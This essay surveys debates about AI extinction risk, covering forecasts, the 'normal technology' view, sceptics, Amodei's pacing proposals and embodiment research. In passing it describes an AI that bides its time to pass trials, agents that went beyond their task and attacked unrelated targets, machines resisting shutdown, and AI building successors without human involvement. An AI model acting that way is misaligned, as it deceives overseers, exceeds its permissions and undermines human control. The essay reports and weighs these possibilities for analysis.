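Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, applied his range to the next 30 years in a BBC radio interview, but people often repeat it without that time limit, as Common Dreams does. The remark by Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, comes secondhand from the blogger Mowshowitz, in *AI #194*. It gives no number, so a "material" risk could mean 2 per cent or 30 per cent.

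It would be a mistake to average these figures. Tegmark's is conditional, so turning it into an overall chance of losing control takes two more numbers:

*P(loss) = P(race) × P(loss if race) + P(no race) × P(loss if no race)*

His statement is compatible with a wide range of overall risks. Suppose he means that the risk is 70 per cent with a race, and the risk without one is 5 per cent. The overall risk is then about 12 per cent if the chance of a race is one in ten, and about 64 per cent if it is nine in ten.

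The time spans differ too. Hardly anyone thinks the risk is the same every year, but if it were, Hinton's 10 to 20 per cent over 30 years would come to about 3.5 to 7 per cent over 10, which would make him less worried than Hubinger. Losing control is also a different outcome from dying, so estimates of the two aren't directly comparable.

### What surveys and panels found

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports a survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median researcher gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Another group was asked about the same outcome happening because people couldn't control AI, and their median was 10 per cent. A narrower outcome can't be more likely than the broader one that includes it, so the wording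 alone seems to have doubled the answer.

Grace and colleagues included physical jobs in their questions about work. As a group, the researchers they surveyed gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When asked about occupations instead of tasks, the researchers gave a later date, 2116, although an occupation is little more than a bundle of tasks. A year earlier, the dates were 2060 for tasks and 2164 for occupations.

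The Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit, ran a tournament in 2022 in which participants estimated the chance of extinction from AI by 2100. The median AI expert put it at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record of predicting world events) at 0.38 per cent. Participants argued with one another for months, but this barely narrowed the gap between the two groups.

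Both groups underestimated how quickly AI would improve. The superforecasters had given it a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts 8.6 per cent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. This is a good reason to distrust the panel's dates. It is weaker evidence against the 0.38 per cent estimate, because someone can misjudge how fast AI will improve and still be right that it is unlikely to kill everyone.

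In April and May 2026 the institute surveyed a newer panel about AGI, which it defined strictly as AI that outperforms 90 per cent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree AGI existed before 2100, and expected it in 2050 if it came at all. Superforecasters said 2047. The median expert's two answers together imply only about a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

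That definition leaves out robots. One question on the forecasting site Metaculus includes them, because its "first general AI system" must be able to assemble a complicated model car from written instructions. In July 2026, Metaculus forecasters expected such a system in October 2032, about four years after a "weakly general" AI that needs no robot. The robot requirement explains only part of the gap, since the stronger system must also pass harder tests of conversation and programming.

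Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, would keep extinction probabilities out of policy altogether. In a 2024 essay, which they list in *At a glance* among their most important, they call such figures too unreliable to use. Insurers can price the risk of car crashes because there have been millions of them. Forecasters of AI extinction have no such record, so their decimals only make a guess look like a measurement. Narayanan and Kapoor seem right about the decimals, but a government still has to decide whether to act, and if it ignores the risk, it is also guessing that the risk is close to zero.

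### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), is the best-known alternative to stories of sudden takeover. In their sense, a "normal" technology can change nearly everything, as electricity did, but the change takes decades and people stay in charge of the technology. They describe what they consider the median outcome and give no probabilities.

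They argue that change will be slow because inventing AI methods, turning them into useful products and getting people to adopt those products are separate steps, each with its own speed limit. Factory owners could buy electric motors in the 1880s, but most of the gain in productivity came only in the 1920s, when they rebuilt their factories around many small motors instead of replacing one big steam engine with one big motor.

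Narayanan and Kapoor also consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent. They argue that being clever doesn't automatically give anyone the power to change things, and that cleverness can't solve some problems. A system ten times as clever wouldn't predict an election ten times as well, because the result depends partly on chance.

They expect people and organisations to keep control of AI, and supervising it to become a growing part of people's jobs. A company can restrict its software's access, as a bank does with a new clerk. AI would have to work well in minor roles before anyone trusted it with important ones, and regulators, courts and competitors would have some influence over its use. They therefore think drastic measures against superintelligence could backfire if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

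The argument that adoption will be slow is strongest in robotics, because somebody has to build, install and repair every machine. Yascha Mounk, who interviewed Narayanan for Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, recalls a 2017 conversation with someone now famous in Silicon Valley. The man pointed out of the window at a green field and said robots would be building skyscrapers there in 18 months.

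The argument is weaker for AI research. An AI company can use a new model to design the next one without waiting for hospitals or factories to adopt anything. Research at Anthropic seems to be speeding up. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports an outside group's finding that the company is developing its systems twice as fast as it did last year. If that led to superintelligence, the machines could do much of the work that slowed the adoption of earlier technologies, such as redesigning factories.

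Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence in trial periods also assumes that an AI will behave the same way after it is given more authority. The AI that Yudkowsky describes, which bides its time, would pass such a trial. According to Outlook India, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks an AI doesn't have to surpass people in every area to be dangerous, only in enough of them.

Narayanan and Kapoor haven't changed their minds in 2026. In August they published two case studies in which AI agents did all the engineering for unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had worked on those questions rejected both results. Two cases are very few, and the agents' success with the engineering is a sign of how far they have come. In other essays this year, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that AI won't replace software engineers and asked whether its risks call for extraordinary government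 intervention. Narayanan told Persuasion that "we're not AI skeptics". He considers existential threats a valid worry and is glad that people study them, but he still expects change to take decades.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explained in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* why it is hard to find a middle ground between their view and *AI 2027*. Two months later, they nevertheless published a joint article with the *AI 2027* team in the magazine *Asterisk*. Both sides agreed that AI would be a normal technology until strong AGI existed, that strong AGI arriving in the near future would not be normal, and that alignment is unsolved. So they disagree mainly about whether something like Agent-4 is coming soon, and much less about what would happen if it did.

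### Sceptics in the autumn of 2026

Another sceptic, Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, responded to Hubinger and Coxon's warnings by dismissing the extinction arguments as "sci-fi" in the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026). Guerrero-Saade is a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council on extreme risks. He suspects that AI companies like these arguments because they attract a certain kind of recruit, which is another version of the "criti-hype" complaint. His claim that the arguments are unsound has better support, because Coxon himself admitted that "it is very difficult to convey specific scenarios".

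Proto Thema's *Μπορεί η Tεχνητή Nοημοσύνη να αφανίσει την ανθρωπότητα;*, a Greek report on a CNN analysis, cites Eric Xing of Carnegie Mellon University, who has doctorates in computer science and microbiology. He compares making a biological weapon to building Lego without instructions, since the pieces don't join up when someone throws them on the floor. The work requires precise conditions, and authorities already monitor laboratories and their supplies. This is a serious obstacle for an AI that works through a few deceived technicians. It would be a smaller obstacle for one with its own robots and laboratories, which is why Soares thinks the turning point comes when robots can build what they need to make more robots.

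Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told CBS News that today's AI is "nowhere near matching or exceeding the general capabilities of humans". *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in November the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. An AI can evidently help to do that without being able to run a household, so Mitchell's statement about general capabilities may still be true, but it is much less reassuring than it would have been five years ago.

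In a post that Common Dreams quotes, the physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein wrote that "there is no risk superintelligence is coming". She thinks the danger is the people she calls "technofascists". If she is right, Tegmark's fear is unfounded, but the president's brother is still a danger, because the robots he has the access codes to don't need to be superintelligent.

Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* is sceptical in a more hopeful way, suggesting that AI is much more plausible as a way to save humanity than to destroy it. AI could help design a universal vaccine or deflect an asteroid, so it might remove more existential danger than it adds. But nature alone has never come close to wiping people out in recorded history, so there may not be much natural danger to remove. The benefits also don't simply cancel the dangers because, as Business Today's *Could AI really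 kill us all?* notes, a defender has to stop many possible attacks, while an attacker needs only one that works.

### Dario Amodei's hopes

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the most detailed case for optimism in his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace". He imagined millions of copies of an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, which he called a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". The AI would have no body, but it could operate laboratory equipment and robots through a computer. He thought it could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10, end most cancer and perhaps double the human lifespan. He thought it could also help poor countries grow much faster, if people made sure the benefits reached them.

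Like Narayanan and Kapoor, Amodei listed things that would limit what intelligence can do, including slow experiments, missing data and human institutions, which is why he predicted a tenfold speed-up rather than a thousandfold one. But he argued that a small number of discoveries, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR, drive much of the progress in biology, and that the same few scientists often make several of them. More talent should therefore produce more discoveries.

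He also thought clinical trials would get faster, since many are slow only because the drugs barely work. The number of patients a trial needs falls roughly with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug that works three times as well needs about a ninth as many. That would shorten recruitment, but doctors would still have to wait to see whether a treatment was safe after five years.

The evidence so far supports the first half of this better than the second. Mitchell, who is no enthusiast, told CBS News that AI has already brought new approaches to weather forecasting and drug design. The Riemann proof suggests that AI can make great discoveries where no experiments are needed, but nobody has yet shown that it can cure diseases ten times as fast.

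His tone has changed since then. In January 2026 he published a 20,000-word warning, "The Adolescence of Technology". Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended it more for its remedies than for its warnings. By September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wanted AI companies to improve their models more slowly, though he still believed AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. He mentioned that his father had died of one that became curable a few years later.

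NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* gives his reasons. AI had begun to help build its successors, and in July a group of OpenAI's agents had gone beyond their task and attacked unrelated targets. He wanted outside evaluators working inside AI companies, common safety standards among companies in democracies, and an international agreement that included China. Companies would use the extra time to find out what happens inside their models and test them properly.

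In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) thinks the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do, and rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. This is a good reason to prefer conditional estimates like Tegmark's to a bare 10 per cent, but it doesn't show that the risk can be made small. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts that it can instead of arguing for it. Amodei's competitors also make some of the choices that affect the risk.

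La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* describes Amodei's proposal for a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days, meant to keep a model from building its own successor without human involvement. Anthropic would start with 14 days, and it postponed the training of its next leading model by at least six weeks. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is scornful. He had already compared Amodei to someone driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who proposes slowing to 50. He now thinks 85 would have been a fairer figure than 50. He supposes that six generations of models separate the start of full self-improvement from something uncontrollable, in which case six waits of 14 days would add up to 12 weeks. Amodei calls the wait an experiment and a first small step, and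 it is hard to see it as more.

### Could fragile machines learn to care?

Tegmark fears billions of robots, but some researchers think the right kind of body could make AI safer. In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) start from the facts that the world can damage living things and that living things can die. A chatbot faces neither danger in the same way, so it has nothing of its own at stake.

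A machine that could break down permanently would have to keep itself running. Christov-Moore and colleagues say the best way to do this over a long period is to keep many options open, which they measure with a quantity called empowerment. In a fully predictable world, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different outcomes the machine can bring about. A robot that can reach eight places in the next minute has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of empowerment. If a wheel jams and the robot can reach only two, it has 1 bit. A robot that has broken down permanently has 0 bits, because every command leads to the same result.

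Care for others is supposed to follow in two ways. First, other agents can expand or limit a robot's options, so a robot that expects to need them has a reason to keep them healthy. Second, a robot never controls even its own body perfectly, so it has no sharp line between itself and the rest of the world, and it may come to treat a reliable partner almost as part of itself. A machine that understood how hard some damage is to undo should also be wary of drastic actions.

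The evidence comes from simulations. In one, an agent gave up some of its own freedom of movement so that a "pet" could move around more. Nobody had told it to be kind, but the researchers had included the pet's condition in what the agent tracked. In another, two agents both had to stay alive. An agent didn't help when it could only see its partner's distress, but did when the partner's needs also counted as its own.

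Christov-Moore and colleagues take this as support, but it seems to count against their view. The agents were vulnerable and mortal in both conditions, and that wasn't enough to make them care. Care appeared when the designers connected one agent's needs to the other's, so somebody still has to solve part of the alignment problem by hand.

Robots that look after people because they depend on human mechanics would also lose that reason once they became self-sufficient. Manufacturers may not want to make mortal robots, since customers will expect a backup of everything a robot has learned in case it breaks. Christov-Moore and colleagues concede that a machine that wants to survive might resist being switched off, but they think a powerful machine with no stake in the world could be worse. Capek's fictional robots knew they would wear out in 20 years and were still violent towards people.

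### Facts, timing and values

Mowshowitz, in *The Three AI Pills*, claims that sincere disagreements about AI are usually about what future systems will be able to do. The *Asterisk* article fits this claim well. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, also distinguishes claims about AI's direction from claims about its speed and scale. Few people in this debate now deny that AI will take over more of the work of improving AI, but they disagree about whether that will take one year or thirty.

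Christiano and the expert panel differ on timing, with his figure at 6 to 12 months and the panel's at 2050. Timing also explains much of the disagreement between Kokotajlo and Narayanan, and events will settle it. Mowshowitz warns in *AI #194* against treating a quiet 2027 as proof that worriers were wrong, since someone who gives an event a 30 per cent chance thinks it probably won't happen. That is fair, but a forecaster who keeps giving 30 per cent for next year should lose some credibility each time the event fails to happen.

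Other disagreements are about facts that wouldn't change if everything happened more slowly, such as whether researchers can tell a well-behaved AI from one that is pretending, and whether intelligence can replace most of the experiments that biology and engineering now need. Xing and Yudkowsky would still disagree about biological weapons if superintelligence were a century away.

How much danger is worth accepting depends partly on people's values. Cancer kills about 10 million people a year. Suppose that slowing AI by a year delayed a cure by a year, and that all those people died as a result. Counting only people alive today, the delay would still be worthwhile if it cut the chance of extinction by more than about 0.12 percentage points, because 0.12 per cent of 8.2 billion people is roughly 10 million. A cut of that size is about an eightieth of the risk Hubinger estimates, but nearly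 a third of the risk for a superforecaster who puts it at 0.38 per cent.

Two people could agree on every number in that sum and still reach opposite conclusions. One might count all the generations who would never be born, which would justify a very long delay. The other might think a patient dying now has a stronger claim than people who don't exist yet.

They might also disagree about whether to hand power to machines that would use it well. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November that "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", according to Common Dreams. Someone who cared only about health and comfort might accept such a handover.
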